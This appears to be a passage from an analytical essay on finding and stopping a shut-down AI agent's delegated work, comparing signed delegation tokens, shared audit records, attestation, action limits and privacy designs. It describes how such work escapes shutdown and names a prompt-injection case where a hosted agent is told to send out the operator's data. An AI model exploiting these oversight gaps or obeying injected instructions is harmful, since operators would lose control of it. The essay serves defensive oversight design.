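R looks up the operator's public key at the operator's web address and verifies the three signatures in order. It confirms that no block widens the permissions in the one before it, that both delegation blocks state a purpose, and that the time is before 5:30 p.m. The chain has used two of its three permitted delegation steps, so the hosted agent may pass the work on once more. AIP recommends tokens that last less than an hour, so a six-hour job needs either an exception, as here, or regular renewals.

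AIP applies each spending limit to a single token and keeps no running total. Agent A could give three resellers $20 each, and all three chains would be valid although together they exceed $50. The permitted actions also don't specify where data may be sent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to anyone else. A hosted agent at R that reads the folder brings the operator's data onto R's machines, and nothing in the table shows that the operator agreed to that.

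The operator's signature is the most useful part of the chain for shutdown. As with a signed ID, the operator could sign a stop order with the same key. The chain adds proof that the job runs on the operator's authority, which gives R a reason to accept an order from someone other than its customer, the reseller. This would largely solve the authentication step. R and its customers would still have to agree that such an order is binding, because AIP defines how to send a token with a request but has no message for stopping the work.

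The chain is much less useful for finding the job. Each party adds its block and passes the whole chain down with the work. At noon R holds all three blocks, but the first is the only one the operator is certain to have. The second may have disappeared with Agent A, and the reseller, which wrote the third, had no duty to send it back.

The chain helps in one case, when the hosted agent needs the operator's market-data folder. Each time the agent reads a file, it has to show the chain to the operator's file service, which can log the names of the reseller and the hosted agent. The operator could then find the job in its own records without asking R. A job that used only public web pages would leave no such record.

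A file service has a reason to demand the chain, because it protects somebody's data and needs to know that the owner agreed. R sells computing time, so it needs no permission beyond a paid-up account. If R insisted on a chain, the reseller could start a new one with itself at the root, and R would probably accept it from a paying customer. Even services that protect data often check nothing. *AIP* cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers that found no authentication on any of them. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a 2026 study of 7,973 live servers, over 40% of which offered tools without authentication.

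### Permission without a name

A macaroon works like a cinema ticket, which admits its holder no matter who bought it. Birgisson and colleagues count this as an advantage, because it protects privacy and lets a service deal with visitors who have no account. A macaroon that reaches the operator's file service proves that its bearer may read the folder, but not which agent the bearer is or who added the caveats.

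Biscuit is similar by default. According to its specification, each narrowing step adds a block to the token and uses a temporary key pair that the holder should destroy at once. The signature proves that whoever added the block was entitled to narrow the token, but doesn't identify them. But the Biscuit library also supports "third-party blocks", which carry an outside party's public key and can be attributed to whoever holds the matching private key.

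AIP requires names, but they may not be specific enough to identify a single running copy of an agent. One kind of identity, suited to long-lived agents, is a web address, such as *AIP*'s example of a "research-analyst" at a company's domain. If the operator runs five hundred copies of its research assistant under one such address, the second block of the chain shows that one of them hired the reseller, but not which one. The other kind is a public key that an agent creates for a single short-lived sub-agent. This key identifies one running copy, but only if somebody recorded which copy received it. The agent-ID token of South, Marro and colleagues can also hold an identifier for a single instance.

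An identifier has the opposite limitation, because R might be certain that a request came from Agent A and still not know whether A had permission to spend $20. Someone who wants to stop all of one agent's work needs the identifier. A provider needs the signed permission when deciding whether to accept the work, or whether the sender of a stop order was entitled to give it. One token can contain both, as AIP's does when each copy has its own key, but a designer has to include each separately.

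### A valid chain and a stopped agent

At 12:01 p.m., Agent A has been off for a minute, but every check on the chain in the table still succeeds. The signatures match, the scope is unchanged, and the permission does not expire until 5:30 p.m.

A signature is evidence of what the signer agreed to when signing. The token doesn't change when the signer stops running, and R can verify it without contacting the operator, which makes offline tokens fast and convenient. The expiry time is only a guess, made in the morning, about how long the work would take. An expired token doesn't show that the agent has stopped, since the agent may have a newer one. The completion block comes closest to a report on what is running, but the hosted agent writes it, and it concerns the end of the job at R. Zhou and Zhang list this among the basic difficulties of controlling agents: a delegated agent can carry on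 after its parent has changed the plan, and a check on the call that started the work won't detect this.

To learn whether Agent A is still running, R has to ask somebody who knows. Macaroons can require this through a "third-party caveat", which makes a token valid only together with a fresh proof from another service. Birgisson and colleagues use one to share a private photograph only with people who are currently logged in to a second website. A's operator could set up a service that issues such proofs only while Agent A is running, and a request at one minute past noon would then fail. But a caveat is checked only when somebody presents the token. R checked it at eleven, when the job arrived, and the hosted agent doesn't have to show it to R again to keep working.

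## The case for shared audit records and attestation

Supporters of shared audit records first want a trustworthy record of who delegated what to whom, so that people can act on it. They don't expect to control every step of a delegated job while it runs. For example, if Provider R checked the permission for Agent A's job at eleven o'clock, the operator may not know at noon that the check took place or that R exists. A shared record would let the operator find out about R and ask it to stop.

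*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes such a system. Mirja Kühlewind works at Ericsson and Henk Birkholz at Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute. Their September draft is a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. They submitted it as individuals, so it has no official standing.

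In one example, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. To claim a refund, the user has to show which of the three agents went wrong. This requires a record connecting the user's request, each hand-over and the purchase.

The example also suggests why companies might cooperate. An honest reseller benefits from a record of what it received and what it sent on, because the record can show that someone else made the mistake. A company at fault has a reason to avoid such records. Financial rules add some pressure to keep them, since firms that handle payments must already be able to attribute and justify those payments.

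### Each party writes its own records

The user's software records prompts and approvals, each agent records its actions and the work it delegates, and each outside service records the requests it receives. No central observer follows the whole job, so an auditor combines these records afterwards.

To make this possible, every request carries an *audit context*, a small set of data about the job. It includes an ID for the whole job, the ID of the event that led to this request, the party now acting and the party it acts for. W3C Trace Context, a web standard that engineers already use to follow requests through large systems, similarly attaches one ID for the whole chain and another for the step that sent the request. Kühlewind and Birkholz would build on this standard, but it has no fields for identity, delegation or permission, so they suggest putting the extra data in either new web headers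 or the access token.

The draft has four types of record. Interaction records cover conversations, including approvals and refusals. Authorization transition records cover changes in permission, such as a grant or a revocation, so that an auditor can determine what an agent was allowed to do at any given moment. Delegation records and action records matter most for finding leftover work.

A delegation record describes one hand-over. In the draft's provisional format, with invented values, the record of Agent A's hand-over to the reseller might look like this:

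```
{
  "event_id": "del-31",
  "trace_id": "study-88",
  "parent_id": "act-30",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-04T11:00:00Z",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": { "type": "agent", "id": "agent-a" },
  "delegatee": { "type": "service", "id": "reseller" },
  "scope": ["market-data.read", "web.search"],
  "constraints": { "expires_at": "2026-12-04T17:30:00Z" }
}
```

Every record of the job has the same `trace_id`, and each record's `parent_id` refers to the event that led to it. When the reseller passes the job to R, it writes a second delegation record with `study-88` as the `trace_id` and `del-31` as the `parent_id`. Anyone who has both records can reconstruct the path from A to R.

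An action record describes something an agent did. Its main fields are the actor, the party it acted for, the service it called, the operation, the delegation chain and the permission in force. If R's hosted agent reads a file in the operator's market-data folder, the record names the hosted agent as the actor, the operator as the party it acted for, and the file service as the target. The draft calls for this record to come from the place where the action took effect, so the file service records the request it received and nobody has to rely on the agent's own account.

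### Keeping the records away from the agent

An agent's records of its own work can help with debugging, but outsiders have little reason to believe them when that agent is under investigation. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat the agent as untrusted. In their design, a logically separate auditing service collects the records and signs them with its own key. *EP Architecture* (2026), another draft, adds that a log under the operator's control is weak evidence if the operator is dishonest or no longer available. It says companies can use ordinary logs when all the work stays within one trusted organisation and no outsider will need the evidence.

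If Agent A's operator only wants the list of A's leftover work to survive the shutdown, a database on another of the operator's machines is enough. An independent store matters when R and the reseller have to trust the record.

Kühlewind and Birkholz also describe a simpler arrangement, in which each agent runs its own store and sends copies of its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with, over their existing connection. They acknowledge that this requires more trust in the companies running the agents. The copies also travel only one step, so R's records would reach the reseller, but Agent A's operator would see them only if the reseller forwarded them.

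### What attestation adds

With signed permission alone, A's operator had to trust R about which program was running the job. Attestation can replace some of that trust with evidence. In the strongest form, a machine's hardware computes a hash of the software as it loads and signs it with a protected key. A verifier compares the hash with the known value for the approved software and issues a signed statement. R could attach this statement to its audit records, giving readers evidence of what was running, and in what configuration, when the recorded event happened. The evidence could also cover the open-weights model on the rented machine if the hardware's measurements included the model file.

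The draft also counts weaker forms as attestation. A service may sign a statement about itself, which shows who made the statement but not whether it is true. If R has no evidence about its machine, the record can state that, and an auditor can decide how much to trust it.

Even the strongest attestation can't show that the records are complete, because genuine, unmodified recording software still captures only what passes through it. If Agent A had reached the rented machine over a connection that bypassed the recorder, the remaining records would still pass their checks. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't handle a hostile service that refuses to record what happened, or companies colluding in every role.

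Attestation doesn't show that a model is safe either. It may establish that R ran a particular model with particular weights, but that model can still follow an injected instruction or misunderstand the task. The draft explicitly leaves the model's alignment unsolved. The evidence also applies only to the time it was signed, so a statement signed at eleven o'clock doesn't prove that the same software was still running at noon.

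### A log that nobody can rewrite

A company could still delete an embarrassing record or replace it with a backdated one. To prevent this, the draft proposes sending important records to a *transparency log*, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to change or remove old ones. The log returns a signed receipt for each entry, which A's operator could later use to prove that a delegation record existed in that exact form when it was registered. The log must also show every reader the same history. Where the stakes justify it, companies can use several logs and compare them, in case the people running one are corrupt.

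Comparing different parties' records can expose gaps that a log alone can't, because a log doesn't reveal records that nobody submitted. If A's delegation record names the reseller, and the reseller has no matching record, the auditor knows that something is missing and whom to ask. But if the reseller and R both withheld their records, the auditor could use A's record to trace the delegation only as far as the reseller.

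Entries open to outsiders raise a privacy problem, because prompts often contain personal or confidential information. The draft therefore lets a company register only a hash of the record and keep the content to itself, though even a hash reveals when an interaction took place. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, worries more about the identifiers that link the records. Services could use them to connect different parts of one person's life, such as a job search and a medical condition.

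Kühlewind and Birkholz offer two remedies, which would affect a shutdown differently. A company could replace the list of earlier parties with an opaque code whenever a request leaves its systems, and keep the key to the code. This would suit A's operator, who could look up the code and quote it in a stop order, while R would learn nothing about Agent A from it. The other remedy is to use a different identifier with each service where nobody needs to link the records. That would protect users better, but the operator could no longer search every company's records for `study-88` and would need each party along the chain to translate its identifier into the next one.

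### Whether ordinary logs would be enough

In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Abhinav Mishra and Kumar Sharad of Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, prove that it is impossible in general for an investigator to reconstruct from existing logs what shared audit records and attestation would show. If it were possible, those measures would be unnecessary.

An investigator wants to know which delegation each logged event belongs to. Ordinary logs contain the events, their details (such as the time, tool and account) and the links between causes and effects. Mishra and Sharad assume that none of this information depends on the delegation. Under that assumption, any two ways of assigning the events to delegations produce identical logs, so the investigator can't tell from the logs which assignment is correct. With only five events and two delegations, there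 are 30 ways to assign the events so that each delegation has at least one.

They give an example with five events. An agent reads a document, searches a Slack channel, reads another document, posts a draft summary to the channel and writes a report. Each event has its own trace ID. Grouping the events by time suggests one job, grouping them by tool suggests two, and grouping them by trace ID suggests five. (A six-event example elsewhere in the paper doesn't work, because grouping by trace and grouping by tool give the same answer there. The proof doesn't depend on it.)

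The proof depends heavily on this assumption, but real logs contain clues, such as the timing and payment data that Anthropic's investigators used. The practical question is how often these clues are misleading, and the paper's simulation partly answers it.

Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway between agents and their tools. When a user gives an agent a task, the gateway creates a delegation ID tied to that user and adds it to the record of every tool call made for the task. If the agent delegates part of the task, the new delegation can link back to its parent. The gateway doesn't need to read prompts. If a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway marks it as unknown, so an investigator doesn't mistake missing information for work that nobody delegated.

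The simulation had 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, and ran each of three workflows 3,000 times. One workflow read from several tools in parallel, one used several cooperating agents, and one involved many retries. Mishra and Sharad compared the gateway with three ways of sorting events without delegation IDs:

| Method | Parallel reading | Cooperating agents | Many retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace IDs | 6% | 100% | 4% |
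| Time windows | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trace IDs, sessions and time windows combined | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The figures are the median share of a delegation's events that each method found. The combined method scores very high, partly because it can find all of one delegation's events by including events from others. The median number of possible groupings it left open ranged from 1,107 with many retries to 107,718 with cooperating agents. An operator who used it to decide what to stop could easily halt other people's jobs. These figures come from the paper's results table, but the accompanying text attributes some of the results to different methods, so the exact values are uncertain.

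The gateway found every event and left only one possible way to group them. Mishra and Sharad say this was bound to happen, because the gateway had already written each event's group into its record. The perfect score covers only calls that went through the gateway, and the simulation routed each call through it with a probability of 80%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that ordinary logs are inadequate than that the gateway works. It also provides little evidence about work spread over several companies. The workflow with cooperating agents happened to produce one connected trace per delegation, which explains why trace IDs did so well there.

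A smaller test with real tool calls produced about 70,000 events. The extra fields increased the average record from 341 to 588 bytes, and the gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Mishra and Sharad expect this overhead to rise in a full-scale system, but it could grow a lot before anyone noticed it next to the time a model takes to reply. They estimate that an investigator would need one to three operations to answer a typical question, compared with six to fourteen using ordinary logs.

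The record format requires an ID for the agent, such as "research-agent", but makes the ID of the running copy and the link to the parent delegation optional. An operator with five hundred copies of one agent would need to make both mandatory to use the records in a shutdown.

With those fields filled in, a gateway would give A's operator a good record of the first step, including the call to the reseller and the call that started the rented machine, even if A's memory was gone. The record would not show what happened inside R. For that, the companies need to exchange records in a common format.

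### The search for a standard

In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session on forming a working group to write a standard for shared audit records (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft joined her as proponents. The IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* describes such sessions as initial discussions of a topic. The plan was to reuse existing standards for permission, attestation and logs where possible. The main additions would be a common data model for audit records and extensions for carrying context from one request to the next.

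Kühlewind filed the request on 22 May and revised it twice within a week. The IETF declined it on 6 July without giving a reason in the request's public history. Overlap with other work may have been a factor, since Kühlewind listed six IETF efforts on related technology.

The session took place at the IETF meeting in San Francisco, which ran from 14 to 20 November. The agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions. It allotted Kühlewind ten minutes for the architecture, including the difference between logging and auditing, and half an hour for open discussion of the group's scope and charter. No result appears to have been published by early December, so it is unclear whether there will be a working group. A favourable show of hands would not have settled the matter. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), from a similar session in July, describes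 votes in the room as non-binding and subject to confirmation on the mailing list.

In one of the first replies to the May announcement, Kieran Sweeney, an engineer, asked for guidance on delegation chains in which some steps use API keys, cookies or custom session tokens instead of OAuth. This matters for model calls because the reseller probably calls R with an API key. If the standard handled only OAuth tokens, the audit context might be lost at the step the operator most needs to trace.

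### Using the records at noon

Suppose all the companies had adopted the draft before Agent A started work. Just after noon, the operator searches its store for delegation records that name A as the delegator. It finds the reseller and the rented machine. It asks the reseller for records with the trace ID `study-88` and learns that R has the job. R's records show whether the hosted agent passed on any of the work. S's records would carry the same trace ID if the software on the rented machine included the context in its requests.

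How long the search takes depends mainly on access to the records. The draft lists as possible future work a search interface that would let an authorised person look up records by agent, workflow or time range. The search might take minutes if the operator could use this interface at each company. But if every company first asked its lawyers whether it could release the records, the job at R would probably finish before the operator found it.

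The records would also help the operator prove that it is entitled to stop the job. R could check the stop order against a delegation record added to a transparency log at eleven o'clock, before anyone had a reason to forge one.

Nothing in the architecture would make R stop. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe auditing as happening after the fact. They say the same records may be usable for real-time enforcement, but leave this out of scope. The sample delegation record has an expiry time, but no job number for R's cancel function, no address for a stop order and no field showing whether the work is still running. The format is provisional, so a working group could add all three.

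The operator could write an authorization transition record showing that it withdrew A's permission at noon. An auditor might later use this record to decide who should pay for the afternoon's work. But the draft doesn't require R to watch for such records, so the hosted agent would keep going until somebody at R ended the job. If that took until five o'clock, the action records would at least list the files the agent had read and the services it had called since noon. The operator would need this information before it could repair any damage.

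## The case for limiting actions instead of identifying agents

Identifiers, signed permissions and shared audit records all depend on somebody supplying accurate information about an agent, and on others passing it along. Supporters of the fourth view want services to be safe even when nobody does this. Because a service may be unable to tell which agent is calling, or whether the caller is an agent at all, they would limit what any caller can do. Some also object to identifiers on privacy grounds, because people who can trace an agent's work can also build a profile of its user.

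### Who is asking, and for what

A service that has identified an agent still has to decide whether to grant its request. Vicki Reyzelman's *Intent, Not Identity* (2026) compares an identity layer for agents to knowing who is at the door, which doesn't settle whether to open it. Flanagan similarly argues that knowing which software sent a request is little help in deciding whether to allow it, and that a service can check that an agent has authority for an action without learning who granted that authority. She suggests that, for some purposes, a service may not need to identify the agent at all.

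A correctly identified agent can still make a harmful request. Prosopo (2026), a company that sells bot detection, lists an agent that copies a shop's catalogue faster than the shop agreed to, one whose user has bad intentions, and one whose credentials a thief is using. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) points out that a prompt injection can also change an agent's behaviour after it has been authorised. For example, the hosted agent at R might show a valid ID at eleven o'clock, then at half past twelve read a web page with a hidden instruction to send the operator's market-data folder to a stranger. If the agent follows the instruction, its ID will still be accurate when it sends the folder.

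Since 1988, security engineers have called a related problem the "confused deputy", in which somebody tricks a program with legitimate authority into misusing that authority. A talk announcement on Meetup presents this as a standing weakness of identity-based access. It also lists the hard case of withdrawing authority from someone you never dealt with directly, which matches the position of Agent A's operator.

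One alternative is to compare each action with what the user asked for. Oracle's *The Problem with Trusting the Model* describes a prototype that does this. When a user asks an agent for this month's sales report, the prototype verifies the user's identity, treats the request as a "locked intent", and checks each of the agent's actions against that intent and company policy before allowing it. If the agent then tried to export the customer list, the export should fail the check, even though the user and the agent were the same.

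This could work well inside one company, which can see both the request and the actions. Between companies, it has the same weakness as an identifier, because R learns the purpose of Agent A's job only if the reseller passes it on, and the reseller can state any purpose. Protection that doesn't depend on the caller's honesty requires limits that the service can apply by itself.

### Limits for every caller

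Tom Loosemore, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, sets out such limits in *Know Your Agent* (2026), an August briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses. He is unsure how often services will be able to tell agents from customers, so he advises them to prepare both for agents that declare themselves and for agents that look just like people. Some agents that run in the cloud sign their requests, but others work through the customer's own browser, phone app or logged-in session and may send the same cookies, account details and device signals as the customer would. Loosemore therefore advises services to treat a valid session as evidence that somebody controls the account, not as proof that a person performed the action.

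He recommends that when an agent declares itself, the service check the operator's signature, confirm that the customer's permission covers this exact action and is still in force, and keep a record. For any consequential action, whoever requests it, the service should also apply its own safeguards, including spending caps, a list of allowed actions, a fresh confirmation from the customer before anything unusual or irreversible, a receipt, and a way to undo the result.

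Loosemore accepts identifying agents, and he would turn away one that used the declared channel without a signature. But he relies on limits on actions when an agent provides no evidence about itself, and these limits also restrain an agent that an attacker has hijacked. Suppose the hosted agent at R tries to buy a $900 dataset through the operator's account with a data supplier. If the supplier requires confirmation of any purchase over $100, it will message the operator first, and it doesn't need to know that R or the reseller exists to do so.

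Loosemore sees early payment schemes as a sign that this approach can work, but not that the problem is solved. These schemes combine a signed instruction, a narrowly limited way to pay and a record of the transaction. He doesn't know whether the approach will carry over to benefits, health, housing or complaints. It may be harder there, since a housing complaint, unlike a payment, has no amount to cap or sum to return. He also doesn't expect the approach to solve the problem of volume. An office could be overwhelmed even if every objection it received were within the limits. In one Dutch municipality, objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a commercial AI platform began filing them.

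The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has similar priorities. It worries most about agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or invest at speed and scale, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the authority has said agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

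### Weak points of caps, confirmations and undo

A spending cap has to apply to a particular account, card or person. If a data supplier caps each account at $100 a day, an agent that can open ten accounts can spend $1,000. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents, which tracks a session's history, scope and budget to reject prohibited combinations of actions. For example, it might let an agent read a confidential file or email an outsider, but not do both in the same session. To enforce that rule, the system must be able to link both actions to the same session. Action limits therefore also need some kind of identifier, although a customer account is often enough. Agent A's leftover work uses the reseller's account at R and a separate key at S, so no single cap covers all of it.

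Confirmations work only if people read them. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites a 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt of 25.4 million browser warnings, in which users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. Those warnings concerned websites, and people may read a question about $900 more carefully. But Digital Applied also cites a 2020 review in which attention to warnings declined after two or three exposures, and an active agent could produce that many questions in a minute. Digital Applied recommends that agents ask first only when nobody can undo the action, which would keep the questions rare.

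The DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, points out that an agent that compares offers, accepts terms and pays almost simultaneously is hard for its user to follow. The user may also find it hard to contest a decision to share data with a third party. Undo is weakest in that case, because a bank can return a payment but nobody can make a third party forget what was in the market-data folder.

### Tracing the work and profiling the user

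Flanagan objects on privacy grounds that a delegated task can reveal more about a person than their browsing does. Web trackers can already record that someone visited several airline sites. An agent's instructions might also show that the person needs a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Checking intent makes this worse, because the service has to learn the purpose of a request before it can check it. Stanford HAI (2026) adds that agents remember context across sessions, tools and platforms, so privacy rules that assume each app keeps its own data are no longer enough.

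Chan and colleagues list similar risks in their own proposal for agent IDs. The times and details of an agent's activities might reveal its user, even though the ID alone doesn't. An attacker could steal the operator's database of which ID belongs to which account, or a government could force the operator to open it. Services could record the IDs they encounter, much as websites use cookies, and an agent that runs for a long time would reveal a lot about its user's preferences. Advertisers and political campaigners could then try to influence that agent through prompts. Services that attached information about users to IDs to predict fraud might unfairly refuse some people. People who object to these risks may have little choice but to use IDs if most agents come to deal only with agents that present them.

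These risks are hard to separate from the benefits, because tracing and profiling use the same search. Suppose the reseller, R and S have all logged `research-assistant-4:7f3a9c`. To find A's leftover work, the operator asks each company for every record with that identifier and combines the answers. A data broker who wanted to profile A's user would do the same. The operator looks for jobs that are still running and the broker looks at what the jobs were about, but both searches depend on every company logging the same identifier.

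*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) formalises this. An agent's partial identity in one domain is the set of attributes it has there, and its partial identities in several domains accumulate into a global view. A design that prevents everyone from combining them also prevents the operator from doing so. A researcher who used data-breach records to follow organisations over many years reports in Fortune (2026) that when identifiers changed or failed to match, one history broke up into several incomplete ones. That protects a user from a data broker, but it could leave A's operator without the record of the job at R.

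Privacy measures can still control who runs the search and under what conditions. Each of the three main proposals makes a stop order slower or less complete.

### Selective disclosure

With selective disclosure, each recipient sees only the facts it needs. Chan and colleagues' design already allows this for the user's identity, but they warn that anyone who gets such information can pass it on.

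A stronger version uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything except that it is true. According to *AI Identity*, an agent could use one to prove that it holds a valid credential, and services could not link one proof to another. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) proposes a single proof that would tie together the agent, the request, its context and the policy it satisfies, while keeping private details hidden.

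Designers may also want to hide the delegation chain. *PCC* (2026) notes that an ordinary anonymous credential can grow with each delegation, so its size and structure leak the chain's length to the holder, or to any outside company that computes the proof for the holder.

That leak is useful to A's operator. Suppose R accepted the job at eleven o'clock based on a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows only that somebody had valid permission for a six-hour market study. When the operator orders R to stop any work that Agent A started, R can answer quickly, but it has no identifier to match against the order. The search misses every job that arrived this way, unless the designers added a hidden label that the operator can recognise.

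### A different identifier for each recipient

Agent A could instead show each company a different label, so that companies comparing their logs would find no match. The operator wouldn't need to store these labels. It could compute them from a secret key *k* with HMAC, the function that macaroons use:

- label for provider Q = HMAC(*k*, "provider-q")
- label for the reseller = HMAC(*k*, "reseller")

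Q and the reseller can't link the two labels without *k*. If the operator kept its own copy of *k* instead of leaving the only one with Agent A, it can recompute both labels almost instantly at noon and put the right one in each stop order. Using separate labels therefore causes little delay for companies the operator can name. If it can't name them all, it could compute a label for every company in a registry and query each one.

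But that search would still miss R. Agent A gave its label to the reseller and may not have known that R would do the work, and so had no reason to create a label for R. As with separate identifiers in audit records, the operator would depend on each company in the chain to translate its label into the next one, and any company might respond slowly or refuse.

*The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) outlines a way to revoke many unlinkable identifiers at once. The owner generates a private set of identifiers and uses a tree of hashes to condense it into a single value, called an identity commitment. A coordinator maintains one list of valid commitments and another of revoked ones. The owner can show a new identifier in every interaction and prove in zero knowledge that it belongs to some valid, unrevoked commitment, without revealing which.

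If Agent A had such a set, the operator could have A's commitment revoked at noon. All of A's identifiers would then fail their next check, without revealing to any service that they belonged together. This would block new requests quickly and completely. But R checked A's proof at eleven, and R can't search its running jobs for the revoked commitment because the design is meant to hide which jobs are connected to it.

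### An intermediary who can make the link

In a third approach, an intermediary holds the connecting information and releases it only on a valid order. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system of this kind, which was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. Three of the paper's four authors work for bodies that run parts of the system, and the paper contains no measurements of the system's use.

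An individual who wants to register an agent first proves their identity to the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry then sends a second agency, the State Information Center, a reference number for that person, and would send any other organisation a different number. The Center links the number to the agent's public key without learning the person's name, while the ministry doesn't know which agent the person registered. Services receive proof that a verified person is behind the agent, but not who it is. To identify the person, a legal authority has to compel the Center to hand over the number and then the ministry to match it to a name.

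He and colleagues acknowledge limits to this protection. A state that can compel both agencies can identify anyone, and no technical control blocks an improper request. Each agency can log its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the two logs to audit a whole trace.

Two legal demands could easily take longer than the five hours left in A's job at R, but A's operator doesn't need them, because they reveal the person behind an agent and the operator already knows who that is. The operator needs the link from the agent to its work, which the Chinese system leaves fairly open. An agent's public identifier is the same at every service, and services that require accountability keep a record of each verified call. This helps with tracing, but it also lets services that compare records build a profile of the agent, though without its user's name. Sub-agents that share their parent's connection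 software also share its key, so they can't be told apart in the records. This is a problem if the operator wants to stop a single sub-agent rather than everything.

An intermediary could instead hold the table that links an agent's different labels. If A's operator asked about its own agent, its signature might be enough to authorize the lookup, and the answer could arrive within seconds. If a victim wanted to stop A's work against the operator's wishes, a court might have to decide first, and the job at R would probably finish before the court ruled. In both cases, the table would include R only if the reseller had registered the label it used there.

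### Agent A under action limits

Now suppose that nobody uses identifiers, but most of the companies limit what their callers can do. With invented values, the limits might affect Agent A's leftover work as follows:

| Company | Limit | Effect after noon |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's file service | Read only, 200 files an hour | The hosted agent at R can keep reading at that rate |
| Data supplier | Confirmation for purchases over $100 | The operator gets a message if the hosted agent tries to buy an expensive dataset |
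| Reseller | $20 for the job | The job stops early if it reaches $20 |
| Provider S | $50 a day for each key | The model on the rented machine loses access to S when it reaches $50 |
| Rental firm | None | The model keeps running |

These limits protect the operator without anyone having to find R, and they would work equally well if a malicious agent removed every label from its requests. Under them, the reseller's job and the calls to S can cost at most $70 that day, plus the rent of the machine. While the operator is still searching, these limits may be the only restraint on the leftover work.

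However, the limits stay the same when the operator shuts Agent A down. The reseller's cap still allows $20 of work, whether or not anyone wants it. The hosted agent can keep running until five o'clock, and the model on the rented machine can run for longer. If they only read public web pages and save their results, they never trigger a confirmation or a receipt, so nobody learns that they are running. An attempt to buy the $900 dataset would alert the operator that something was still active, but the supplier's message might not show where it was running.

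If the recruited model writes malicious software or thousands of personalised scam messages, somebody can use the results later through a service with weaker limits, or in many small actions that each stay below a cap. A sceptic could reply that a model which only computes harms nobody except the person paying for it, but that is less convincing in these cases than for a market study, where it is roughly true.

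He and colleagues argue more generally that no preventive system catches everything, and that a person harmed by what gets through needs a way to find out who is legally responsible. One would expect them to conclude this, since they are defending a tracing system. But Loosemore also wants services to keep evidence of what an agent did, so that people can challenge the result when the limits fail.

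## Whether the identifier reaches the company that runs the recruited model

Supporters of action limits expect that requests will often arrive without information about the originating agent, and for calls between companies they are mostly right at present. Supporters of identifiers, signed permission and shared audit records all expect some of that information to arrive. OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs have fields that could carry an agent's identifier, but customers can leave them empty, and neither provider checks what customers write in them. If a reseller drops the contents of these fields, provider R cannot tell that they existed.

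### The fields in current APIs

OpenAI has one field for the person behind a request, `safety_identifier`, which replaced the older `user` field. According to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*, developers should give each user a unique string and hash the username or email address so that OpenAI doesn't receive it. For a visitor who hasn't logged in, they can send a session ID. Anthropic's equivalent, `metadata.user_id`, is also optional. Anthropic asks for an opaque string, which it may use to help detect abuse.

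In both cases the customer makes up the string. The provider can recognise it when it appears again, but can't tell whom it belongs to.

Anthropic's *Create User Profile*, a beta feature, lets a platform that builds on Anthropic's models register each customer and receive a profile ID. The platform then sends that ID in the `anthropic-user-profile-id` header with every request it makes for that customer. By default, a profile represents an individual who uses the platform's product, but the platform can mark it "passthrough" to show that it represents a company that the platform resells access to. The profile can include a name, a country, the date the customer signed up, hashes of the name and email address, and up to 16 free-form entries.

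If R had the same feature, the reseller could register Agent A's operator as a passthrough company, and the six-hour job would arrive at R under that company's profile. This is the closest match in the two providers' documentation to what the operator needs. But the name on a profile is optional, even for resold access, and Anthropic's *User Profiles* warns that Anthropic does not verify the details a platform supplies. The platform can send a customer a link to a Verification Portal, and the profile can show whether Anthropic has granted that customer a particular kind of trust, such as "cyber". This applies to the customer as a whole, and the profile doesn't show which of the customer's agents is calling. The reseller also still decides which profile to attach to each request.

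An operator could put an agent identifier in the user field anyway. The earlier example, `research-assistant-4:7f3a9c`, has 27 characters and would fit. But the field holds only one string, so it can't identify both the user and the agent. If the provider blocked that string because of abuse, the block would stop one running copy of the agent, but the same user could start another.

A signed identifier is harder to fit in. Vercel, whose gateway gives customers access to many companies' models, limits the user string to 64 characters, but the smallest token in the *AIP* proposal takes 356 bytes. The gateway cuts longer strings to 64 characters in one of the request formats it accepts, which would destroy a signature. A free-form entry in an Anthropic profile can hold 512 characters, enough for the smallest AIP token, but Anthropic describes no check on what a platform writes there.

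### Signed identities for a customer's own programs

Both companies do check signed identities when a customer's own programs call them. The method, workload identity federation, replaces the API key. A program first gets a short-lived signed token from an identity system its company already uses, such as Amazon's cloud or GitHub, and sends it to the model provider. The provider verifies the signature and compares the token's contents with a rule set by the customer's administrator. If they match, the provider returns a short-lived access token for a *service account*, which belongs to a program instead of a person.

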